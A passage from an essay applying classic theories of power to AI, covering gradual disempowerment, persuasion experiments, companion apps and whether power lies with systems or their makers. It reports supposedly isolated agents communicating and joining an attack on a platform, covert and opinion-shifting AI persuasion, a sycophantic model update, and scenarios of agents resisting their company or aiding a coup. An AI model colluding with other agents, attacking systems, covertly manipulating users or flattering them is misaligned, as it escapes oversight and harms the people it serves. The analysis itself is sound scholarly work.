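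Competition between states may strengthen the effect Lindblom described. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states have an incentive to remove barriers to AI companies that might add to national power. Such a government fears that regulation will lead to job losses and weaken it against its rivals. Strange wrote in the 1990s that markets had become the masters of governments on many important issues. Thirty years later, Bosoer agrees in *Between retreat and return* that large technology companies have structural power, but sees no clear sign that the state is retreating.

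These writers attribute the structural power to companies and governments. An AI system could have some of its own if it controlled any of Strange's four structures, for example by deciding which firms get credit. It would also need some discretion in those decisions, or the power would belong to whoever wrote its lending rules.

### What happens when institutions no longer need people

Ordinary workers also have a kind of automatic structural power. A government that depends on income tax needs people who are healthy and educated enough to earn good wages, so it has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals even if nobody demonstrates for them.

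*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), examines what would happen if AI removed this need. It distinguishes two things that keep economies, cultures and states working in people's interest. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, which exists because these systems cannot function without human participation.

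The process could begin when firms replace workers with cheaper AI, which pushes competitors to do the same. As wages shrink, governments collect less tax from workers and more from the owners of AI systems, so they lose less by neglecting people who no longer earn much. Consumers also lose influence, since a household with little income has few purchases to withhold. People could still vote, but the officials they elected would run a state that depended on AI for its revenue and much of its work.

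Humans could lose influence without any AI system seizing power or even wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect each change to be small, but think that together they could take away human influence permanently. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that trouble in one area could spread to others. For instance, an economy that no longer served people might produce very rich companies, and rich companies have often influenced governments.

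Oil states are a rough precedent. A government funded by oil revenue needs little from its taxpayers, and many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of revenue does not determine how it treats its people.

The argument also complicates Lindblom's, in which the recoil hurts governments mainly through unemployment. If AI did most of the work, a company that moved abroad would take few jobs with it, so its warnings about unemployment would worry ministers less. They might instead fear losing its taxes or the services its AI systems provided.

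Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the scenario implausible because it leaves out conflict. The scenario includes feedback that makes the danger worse, such as one firm's automation pushing others to automate, but none that would slow it. Societies in the scenario move towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička regards this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

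People also act on what they expect. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may cause the failure themselves. Workers who expect AI to replace them might organise, strike or elect a government hostile to AI years before it could take their jobs. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a social singularity, and thinks it could be more disruptive than the technology. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

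Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. But resistance has often worked because armies needed soldiers and factories needed workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. A general strike would be a serious matter for a government while people still did half the country's work, but it might go unnoticed once AI did nearly all of it. The objection therefore gives good reason to expect a fight over AI, though people would have a much better chance of winning it early.

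### Mann's four sources of power

The banks in Woll's study got what they wanted without organising, but the sociologist Michael Mann thinks that in most of history power has come from organisation. He regards a society as overlapping networks through which people organise one another, and divides these networks into four kinds. Ideological power comes from organising people around shared meanings and values, and economic power from organising production and trade. Military power is organised violence, and political power is the central regulation of a territory, mainly by states.

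In *An interview with Michael Mann*, Mann says that Weber identified only three sources of power, and that the campaign for nuclear disarmament persuaded him to treat military power as a separate source in his own theory. Mann calls society a "patterned mess" because networks of power rarely have the same boundaries. A medieval village might have belonged to a church that covered most of Europe, a kingdom whose officials seldom visited, and a market that reached only a day's walk away.

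People can often turn one kind of power into another. A popular singer, for example, may grow rich and then endorse a candidate. But each kind also develops in its own way, and a senior police official may have much political power without ever becoming rich or famous.

All four kinds have so far needed the cooperation of many people. The table shows whose cooperation each has needed and how AI systems could replace it.

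| Source of power | Whose cooperation it has needed | What AI systems could change |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Preachers, teachers and journalists | One model could talk to millions of people at once |
| Economic | Workers and managers | Owners of computers could produce goods with few employees |
| Military | Soldiers, who can refuse to fire | Drones could fight without soldiers near the battle |
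| Political | Officials, who can delay or leak | AI agents could carry out decisions without delay |

Each of these changes would first help whoever commands the systems. For example, a general with obedient drones would gain military power without the drones gaining any.

*The Digital Gorilla* goes further and treats AI as an actor in its own right, alongside the state, enterprises and people. It uses five kinds of power where Mann uses four, and holds that AI might in principle dominate all five. It says AI's power now lies mostly in the control of information and of the stories people tell, which Mann would count as largely ideological. If Mann is right that each source of power has its own logic, ideological power would not automatically bring AI systems money or weapons. For example, a model that millions of people trusted for advice would still need someone to give it access to a bank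 account.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

Mann also distinguished two ways in which a state can be strong. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routinely negotiating with the rest of society. Mann illustrated it with a monarch who can have anyone close at hand beheaded on a whim. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. An ancient emperor might have had the despotic power to kill any courtier but lacked the infrastructural power to find out what a distant farmer earned. A modern democracy has enough infrastructural power to deduct tax from almost every wage, though it cannot execute people at will.

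AI systems mostly add to infrastructural power, which is a state's capacity to carry out its decisions across society. Payments software already does this by letting a government send a pension to every retired person on the same morning. A model that read every tax return and planning application would extend the state's reach further. But a system can carry out decisions without influencing them.

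AI could indirectly increase despotic power. Rulers have had to negotiate with generals, tax collectors and local officials because they could not govern without them. If AI systems did these people's work and always obeyed, a ruler could stop negotiating. The state would then have both kinds of power, as the most controlling states of the twentieth century did, but far fewer people could restrain it by refusing to cooperate.

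### Who would outflank whom?

In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), Mann asked why large groups so often obey small ones. He answered that the large group is organisationally outflanked. Its members have no organisation of their own that could resist, and they live inside organisations that others control.

For example, suppose 10,000 peasants live in a hundred villages and their lord has 200 horsemen. The peasants outnumber the horsemen fifty to one, but if the villages cannot coordinate, the horsemen can ride to one village at a time and outnumber the peasants there two to one. Beliefs can also weaken the peasants. Mann told Adereth that peasant revolts tended to fail because the rebels still trusted the monarch and blamed evil advisers.

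At present, human organisations outflank AI systems. A company may run many thousands of copies of a model, but it decides what each copy remembers, which copies can communicate and when they stop. If one copy refuses an instruction, the company can deal with that copy separately from the others.

This advantage depends on keeping the copies apart. In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. It also reported that about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

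Acting together once is easier than building an organisation in Mann's sense, which has to last and control supplies. To resist a company for a month, a group of AI agents would need computers that the company could not switch off.

Outflanking could also work against the people who use AI. If the company that runs a model raises its prices or changes what the model will do, each user can complain or leave, but users who do not know one another cannot easily act together.

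A small group of people with many AI agents might also gain power over everyone else. The planners of a military coup normally have to persuade officers that other officers will join, and any officer who hesitates may reveal the plan. Planners whose agents always obeyed would have far fewer people to persuade. Such a takeover seems easier to bring about than a revolt by the agents themselves, because the agents would not need shared aims of their own.

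Woll's banks show that a disorganised group can sometimes do well, but automatic structural power works mostly by blocking change. Governments may protect the AI systems that their hospitals and tax offices rely on, even if those systems never communicate. To get something new, such as control over their own data centres, the systems would probably have to organise or find people willing to organise for them.

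### Arendt on strength and power

In *On Violence* (1970), the philosopher Hannah Arendt used "strength" for something that belongs to an individual person or thing, and "power" for something that belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. A mayor has power because enough people support the office, and loses it if they withdraw their support, even if the mayor is as healthy and clever as before. By this definition, the system in the locked room has great strength but no power, and improving it would only increase its strength.

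Arendt's distinction is harder to apply to a thousand copies of one model. She thought of power as the ability of different people to act in concert. Copies that all refuse a request because they have the same dispositions are more like one strong individual in a thousand places. If the copies divided up a task, made agreements and kept them, they would be more like a group in her sense.

She also argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, because even a dictator needs police and informers who are willing to obey. She allowed for one future exception, robot soldiers, which could remove the human factor and let one person with a button destroy anyone. Even that person would need the robots to keep obeying and would depend on whoever repaired and recharged them.

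## Power over agendas and wants

Soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate only if refusing occurs to them. A ruler who keeps a question from coming up, or who gets people to want what the ruler wants, may never face a refusal. Two well-known criticisms of Dahl concern these less visible forms of power, which matter for AI because AI systems seldom give people orders but often choose what people see, draft what they sign and advise them on what to do.

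### Keeping matters off the agenda

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied power in New Haven by following decisions on matters such as schools and urban renewal and recording whose proposals won. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method covers only matters that reach a decision. A group that stopped complaints from reaching the council would not be recorded as a winner, because no vote would have taken place.

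Bachrach and Baratz imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence. He may fear looking disloyal, expect nobody to support him, or assume that a committee would bury his proposal. The minutes record no disagreement, but a researcher could still discover this second dimension of power, since the professor has a grievance and might admit it in private. Where nobody has even a private grievance, Bachrach and Baratz thought the researcher should presume that people agree.

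An AI system that selects what people see can keep things off an agenda without frightening anyone. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, a model passes ten applications to the manager, and the manager freely picks one. Someone who watched only the manager would think the model had no influence, though it had ruled out 290 people. Dahl's subtraction could reveal that influence, but only if somebody thought to give the manager a different shortlist.

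Changing the order in which people see options may be enough to shift their opinions. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) had 1,137 Americans research topics such as fracking on a mock search engine. When the rankings favoured one side, people's opinions moved towards it. Epstein and Li had chosen people without strong opinions on the topic, which probably made them easier to sway.

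Drafting also gives a system influence over what people discuss. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An AI assistant, set to either praise or criticise social media, proposed text at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds.

If the assistant suggested a topic, such as addiction or bullying, at least once, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. In the text that writers composed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. One writer disliked the assistant's cheerful suggestions and wrote rebuttals, so the assistant influenced the topic even though the writer disagreed with it. Another denied any influence, saying they had rejected some suggestions.

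The writer's own choice of topic may explain part of the fourfold difference, because an assistant that completes sentences will often suggest a topic the writer has already started on. But people who had the critical assistant also wrote more about harms, and people who had the positive one wrote more about benefits. Bhat and colleagues compare this with the way newspapers influence which issues their readers think about.

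AI can also change the opinion a document expresses. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a model rewrote people's texts about gun control. According to a classifier, 21% of the texts opposing gun control supported it after the rewrite, while fewer than 1% changed in the other direction.

Writing with AI sometimes removes the writer's opinion. In a small experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and extensive use of AI raised the proportion of essays that took no side by 69%. If residents used such a tool to write to their council, the councillors might see less disagreement than the residents felt.

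### Shaping what people want

Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that Bachrach and Baratz looked only for grievances that somebody had suppressed, and so missed the power to prevent grievances from forming. This is his third dimension of power. People who think their place in society is natural or unchangeable may comply without any threat, and may sincerely say that they are content.

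His main example came from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary did not pass one until 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, had built Gary and dominated its economy.

Crenson found that U.S. Steel had done very little to oppose pollution control. Its reputation was enough to keep most people from pushing for controls for years, because they expected it to object and depended on it for jobs. He also examined 51 American cities and found that dirty air was less likely to become a political issue where local leaders thought industry was powerful.

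Crenson's Gary case fits Bachrach and Baratz's account at least as well as it fits Lukes's, because people in Gary may have wanted clean air and kept quiet, like the professor. Lukes himself placed Crenson's study on the borderline between the second and third dimensions of power.

In his second edition, in 2005, Lukes redefined power as a capacity that its holder may never need to use, whereas he had previously defined it by its exercise. The new definition better fits the case of U.S. Steel, which took little action. He also conceded that he had described only domination, and that someone with power over others can use it in their interests, as a good teacher does.

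On the revised view, an assistant that could reshape its users' wants would give somebody power over them even if it never did so. Reading the assistant's ordinary answers would not reveal that power, but researchers can test what happens when an assistant tries to change people's minds.

### Open and hidden persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model.

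AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

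These effects mostly faded, whereas Lukes was interested in beliefs that last for generations. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people were offered a second £1 about four and a half months after the first, their donations showed no remaining effect.

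He was also interested in influence that people do not notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

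The covert campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small shift.

One reason is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings for it. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings got more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

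Concluding from this experiment that a chatbot company has little power over opinion would commit Morriss's exercise fallacy. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave the chatbot a restrained instruction and studied one issue for eight weeks. Everyone in the comparison groups also used a chatbot, so the experiment measured what the secret instruction added. Any influence that ordinary chatbots have on all their users would cancel out.

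Biased autocomplete seems able to change people's opinions without their noticing. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a study led by researchers at Cornell University, in which people answered survey questions on issues such as the death penalty. Some saw suggested text that favoured one side, and their attitudes moved towards that side even if they used none of the text. They tended not to notice the bias or the change in their views, and warning them before or after the task did not help.

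Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning of a few sentences about how people can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate gave some protection against political persuasion. Perhaps readers can treat a chatbot's argument as someone else's, while a suggestion that appears as they type feels like the start of their own thought.

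The experiments come close to different dimensions of power:

| Experiment | What the AI system or search engine did | Closest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued openly for a policy or a donation | First |
| Epstein and Li | Put one side's pages higher in the results | Second |
| Bhat and colleagues | Suggested topics while people wrote | Second |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly over eight weeks | Third |
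| Cornell autocomplete study | Suggested one-sided answers | Third |

None of these studies followed a real council or company to see whether an AI system kept a grievance from coming up, and none showed people accepting an arrangement that harmed them because a system had changed what they wanted. The central claims of Bachrach and Baratz and of Lukes therefore remain untested for AI.

### The better argument or the nearest adviser

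An adviser's influence may come from its ability to argue well or from its position as the one people always consult. Hackenburg and colleagues gave human and AI persuaders nearly the same position, a short conversation with a stranger, so most of the difference in their influence must come from ability.

That ability came mainly from speed. The AI replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match theirs, it did exactly as well as the debaters, who had by then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, review their own past conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place.

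The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. So AI won by making more claims, and the experiment gives little reason to think its individual arguments were better. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, which helped the AI because debaters could not send text prepared in advance.

Persuasive ability also varies between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

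Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, with an AI summary either at the top of the page or in the middle. The top position moved attitudes further in the summary's direction, by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

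An adviser's position also includes its reputation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with the same version of ChatGPT. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first told people that its training data favoured the other party's sources.

Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with the chatbot they built, which gave it a strong position in one sense. But consulting an assistant about dinner and holidays does not make it an adviser on basic income. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting. Only about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

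The number of people an adviser reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose one open conversation moves support for a policy by 21 points, as in the experiment. If one adult in a hundred has such a conversation, national support moves by about 0.2 points. A model half as persuasive that reached one adult in ten would move national support by about 1 point.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nobody has yet found evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although every campaign has access to the technology. We would expect this if reach is the main limit on persuasion. The lack of findings is weaker evidence against covert persuasion, which would be hard to detect even if it worked.

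An adviser may also have influence without arguing. Someone who has followed an assistant's advice on tax, travel and medicine for ten years may take its next answer on trust. The longest of these experiments lasted about three months, so they cannot show how much that kind of reliance adds to an adviser's influence.

### What would people have wanted otherwise?

The main objection to the third dimension is that nobody can know what people would have wanted without the influence. If people in Gary said the smoke did not bother them, a researcher needs grounds for claiming that it would have bothered them without that influence. Nelson Polsby and other defenders of Dahl's approach doubted that researchers could study things that never happened.

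Without such a ground, no evidence could count against the theory. Bahrami (2025), who applies Lukes's ideas to AI, writes that people governed through AI are often unaware of their oppression. That may be true, but if unawareness is a sign of oppression, no amount of contentment could be evidence against the claim.

Lukes replied that the question is hard but not hopeless. Researchers can compare similar places. East Chicago, for example, gives some idea of what Gary might have done. They can also watch what people do when control over them weakens. Lukes pointed to India, where people in the lowest castes had supposedly accepted their place, yet many converted to religions that offered an escape from caste. Some wants need little proof, since people would rather not breathe poison if they can have clean air without losing their jobs.

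The Indian example may be weaker evidence than Lukes hoped. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott argued that subordinate people often only pretend to accept their position because dissent is dangerous. If people leave a subordinate position as soon as they can, perhaps nobody had shaped their wants, and the power over them belonged to the first two dimensions.

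Experiments on AI can use a control group, which Lukes did not have. Velez and colleagues can estimate what their users would have thought about basic income without the covert argument, because they randomly chose which users would get it. This answers the objection for groups, but not for any particular person. Such estimates will become harder to make if nearly everyone grows up with similar assistants, because researchers will struggle to find people whom AI has not influenced.

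A control group also cannot show whether the influence was bad for people. According to a review that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a possible test, which compares the opinion changes AI conversations produce with those in deliberative polls, where citizens study an issue and discuss it together. If the changes are similar, AI's influence looks more like informed reflection, at least to people who trust deliberative polls.

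How an adviser changes someone's mind also matters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Lukes was undecided about whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because it changes what people do but they freely accept the reasons.

Even open persuasion by AI may leave people less free than this suggests. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how far participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the proportion of its claims that were false. Participants could inspect the reasons they were given, but they had little time to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

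### Is anticipation a fourth face of power?

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI adds a fourth "face", or dimension, to the three faces of power. They call it pre-emptive power, the power to forecast likely events and change the outcome in advance. Systems predict events, rank possible futures, prepare resources and rules, and act when certain conditions arise. By the time anybody makes a visible decision, many of the alternatives are no longer available.

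Tumin and Edelmann consider shaping the information and options that others see to be only anticipatory influence. It becomes pre-emptive power when a system, or the people working with it, can also act on a forecast. For example, a hospital's prediction that a patient will get worse has little effect if it sits in a report, but it changes who gets treated first if it automatically moves the patient up the queue.

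Much of this already fits the three older dimensions of power. A patient whom the model never flags is like a complaint that never reaches the council. Tumin and Edelmann reply that the older theories assume that human institutions shape the setting for decisions and change at a human pace. Greater speed may leave people no time to object, but Bachrach and Baratz already described how power can stop people from objecting.

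Other cases fit less well. Suppose a city wants to build a waste plant and uses a model to forecast which neighbourhoods would protest. It builds where the model forecasts the least protest, before anyone there has heard of the plan. Nobody has lost a vote or suppressed a grievance, and nobody's wants have changed. Here the city anticipates how residents would react, whereas in Gary the townspeople anticipated what the company would do. Lukes's broadest definition, under which one party has power over another when it affects them in a way that goes against their interests, would cover this case, but his account of shaped beliefs would not.

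Pre-emption therefore seems to add something to the three dimensions, but it predates AI. In 1984, the consultants Cerrell Associates advised California's Waste Management Board on which kinds of communities would resist waste-burning plants least. AI could make such forecasts cheaper, and precise enough to cover single households. Tumin and Edelmann do not test their framework. One test would be to compare where unpopular buildings go in towns whose officials have such forecasts and in similar towns whose officials do not, much as Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago.

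## Whether the power belongs to the AI system or to those behind it

When a city puts a waste plant where a model forecasts the least protest, residents could blame the model, the officials who followed its forecast or the company that built the model. Under most theories of power, at least one of these would have power over the residents, but the theories differ on which.

An AI system can occupy a powerful position without holding the power itself. A king's messenger can empty a village by reading out an order, but the power belongs to the king as long as the messenger only reads what he was given. If the messenger starts making up orders and the king never finds out, some of the king's power has passed to the messenger. The dispute over AI is largely about whether AI systems only deliver other people's decisions or have begun to make their own.

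### Systems as means

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, classes algorithms with laws and parents' instructions as means of governing, which people can use to nudge others, force them or close off their options in advance. Someone who argues with a company's chatbot is really dealing with the people who designed or deployed it. Lazar holds that relations with bots can "thus far" be reduced to relations between people, though generative AI may change this.

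A means of exercising power can be active. Lazar stresses that algorithms monitor the people they connect and intervene as events unfold. A guard dog does much the same, and its owner can still use it to keep people out.

In a 2025 preface to *Power: A Radical View*, published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes also attributes social power to individual or collective agents and not to machines or algorithms, partly because we hold the powerful responsible for what they do. He relies on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, in which Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues class large models with technologies such as printing and internet search, which organise information that people have produced. Lukes adds that models cannot stand back and distinguish what is moral from what is merely customary.

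The comparison with printing fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits agents that join an attack on another company, as METR reported that OpenAI's agents did. Moral judgment also seems to matter more for responsibility than for power, since a dictator who could not tell a moral rule from a custom would still be powerful. *Artificial Persons* (2026) finds no conceptual reason why an AI system could not form judgments and limit its own actions in light of moral norms, and it argues that the most advanced language models are already considerably skilled at this.

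Narayanan and Kapoor place power with people for a different reason. In a passage from their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they break intelligence down into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can drain marshes and dam rivers because they have better tools. On this view, a more capable AI system is a better tool and adds to the power of whoever uses it. In Morriss's terms, calling the tool itself powerful would be the vehicle fallacy.

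An AI agent that can move money, hire contractors and rewrite software can modify its environment, so defining power as the ability to do so does not by itself keep power in human hands. Narayanan and Kapoor expect power to stay there because they expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling it. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI systems' power are, and should be, external to the systems.

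The claim that AI is a tool is therefore partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. If the controls failed, AI systems could have power by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the forecast in *Import AI 458* (2026). He argues that nobody will be able to treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects.

### Companions that a company can rewrite

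In February 2023, Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from its AI companion app, Replika. Users found companions they had talked to for months or years "cold" or "a different person". Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that such cases show who controls the relationship.

Lange argues that the provider has "constitutive control" over a companion, meaning that it determines how the companion responds, can change this without the companion's consent or resistance, and can end the companion's existence as a continuing character. People often have one of these capacities in their own relationships, since anyone can end a friendship, but no outsider has all three over somebody's friend.

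In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) call relationships with AI "layered" because the provider shapes what happens between the user and the system, much as parents shape what happens between a nanny and a child. Lange thinks this comparison understates the provider's control. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire somebody else. A provider can change the system's temperament overnight but keep its name, face and record of past conversations.

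Lange concludes that the relationship with an AI companion has three positions but only two agents, the user and the provider. In Rostand's *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides beneath Roxane's balcony and gives Christian the words that win her love. Roxane cannot hold Christian answerable for words he did not choose, and when she speaks to him she is not addressing Cyrano. A Replika user who complains to the companion about an update is in Roxane's position, because the companion did not make the update.

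The provider need not script every reply for this argument to hold, because the companion improvises within limits the provider sets and can change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse harmful ideas, then withdrew it within days. The withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI controlled the model. But OpenAI itself called the update too sycophantic, so a disposition that nobody had intended probably shaped what users heard during those days. Withdrawing the update also could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

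Lange confines the argument to systems that cannot resist their providers. If a companion runs on the user's own computer and the user controls its settings, the user, not an outside company, has the power to rewrite it. A system could hold such power itself only if it were much more independent. Lange's model of independence is a friend whose dispositions persist against outside pressure. For example, her employer may change how she behaves at work but cannot rewrite her character.

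### AI as an actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that power can belong to the AI system itself. They count some advanced AI systems as actors in society, as enterprises are, because of how the systems function, whether or not they are conscious or count as persons. The printing press amplified human speech and electricity powered human industry, whereas AI systems now screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with little human involvement. The paper treats this as exerting power directly.

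They blame the neglect of this power on an "analogy trap", the habit of treating AI as an older kind of thing. If lawmakers treat a system as a product, they tend to check its safety when it enters the market. If they treat it as a platform, they give individuals a right to complain about particular decisions. In both cases, lawmakers don't assess how much the system has come to shape public debate or the economy as a whole.

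Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also point out that the effects of these systems are neither fully predictable nor fully attributable to any one person. But that is also true of traffic jams, which have no power. Their comparison with enterprises is stronger, because a bank can have power that none of its employees has individually. However, the comparison also supports the view that the power belongs to those behind the system. If the power to refuse a loan belongs to the bank when a department of fifty people makes the decisions, it could still belong to the bank after software replaces the department.

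The French sociologist Bruno Latour counted many more things as actors. He helped develop actor-network theory, which traces how people and things bring about results together. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers as a police officer might. Latour thought that things could permit, encourage, block or forbid actions, provided a researcher could observe traces of what they did. He saw power as the result of many such connections rather than something that somebody owns. On his account, the power to slow traffic belongs neither to the speed bump alone nor to the council that installed it.

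*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in *Thesis Eleven*, uses Latour's ideas to rework the concept of power-seeking. In the article's sense, a non-human actor seeks power if it tends to extend its activity in ways that would increase its ability to act or its control over others, whether or not it wants anything. For example, a chatbot's attentive and flattering manner encourages people to rely on it. Their conversations supply data, which developers use, along with computing power, to build a more capable successor. The definition departs from Latour because it includes power that an actor may gain in the future, which has not yet left any traces.

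This may fairly describe how chatbots spread, but it does not show whose power is growing. The definition also covers warships, missiles and even regulations. A company that wants to keep its customers has its own reason to make a chatbot flattering. If the flattery stopped as soon as the company asked for less of it, the company's aims could explain the whole process. According to the article, the philosopher Susanne Lettow similarly objects that theories of this type cannot distinguish human from non-human agency well enough to describe how some people dominate others.

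Michel Foucault distinguished the capacities people exert over things from power, which he thought existed only between people. *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* argues that excluding non-humans from power relations is itself an exercise of power. But someone may also gain from including them. For example, a company that tells a customer "the algorithm decided" may hope the customer won't ask who chose the algorithm.

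### Rights and duties that come with a role

Football players stop when the referee blows a whistle, but they are supposed to play on if a spectator blows an identical one. The referee has deontic power, meaning the rights and duties that other people recognise in a role. The philosopher John Searle argued that people create all institutions by declaring that something has a certain status, as when a community counts pieces of paper as money. Deontic power is part of a party's position, since the referee would lose it if the league withdrew the appointment.

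Maas, Durán and van den Hoven, in *Not a black box, but an empty one*, consider whether AI systems have deontic power. They compare John, a teacher, with Joe, who is not one. Joe might know just as much mathematics, but only John's marks count. Although nobody appoints an AI system as a school appoints John, people tend to see AI systems as more objective and give them epistemic authority, treating their outputs as knowledge. People also write guidelines for how AI systems should behave, which suggests they expect the systems to meet something like duties.

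Maas and colleagues call this deontic power "normatively empty". If somebody asks why John's marks should count, his school can point to his training and appointment. Developers and their customers simply put AI systems into use, although the systems' design includes contestable choices about values.

One sign of informal deontic power is who has to explain their decisions. If doctors can follow a diagnostic system without giving a reason but have to justify to colleagues any decision to override it, the system has something like a right to be followed, even if the hospital's written policy calls it advisory.

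It is harder to see how a system could have the duties. Earp and colleagues observe that people's expectations depend on a chatbot's role. Changing the subject when a user says they are lonely seems wrong for a mental health screener but reasonable for a maths tutor. Lange accepts that companion chatbots create such expectations but argues that nobody inside the conversation bears the resulting obligations. When an update makes a companion's caring replies indifferent, the companion did not choose to let the user down, and the company never took part in the conversation.

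A system that has rights but no duties is probably acting on somebody else's behalf. A cashier can promise a refund, but the shop owes the money. If doctors defer to a diagnostic system only because the hospital tells them to, the system's authority likewise comes from the hospital. If they keep deferring after the hospital tells them to rely on their own judgment, the authority comes from the system's reputation, and the hospital cannot easily take it away.

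The law might one day make such authority formal. Su and Teo argue in *Can AI Agents have Rights?* that as AI agents become more embedded in social life, pressure grows to fit their actions into existing rules on responsibility and liability. They separate the question of rights from whether agents are conscious, and consider rights as a way to limit companies' power over AI. But a right would limit a company's power only if the company's own agent could use it against the company. If the company decided how the agent used the right, the company would gain the power instead.

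### A test based on delegation

The same problem arises when one person acts for another. Economists call the person who delegates a "principal" and the person who acts an "agent". Suppose a hotel's owner lives abroad and leaves a manager in charge. The owner sets the room prices and can check them online, so the owner keeps the power over prices. The manager also chooses the staff, and the owner never meets the people the manager turns down, so the owner cannot easily control the manager's power over them.

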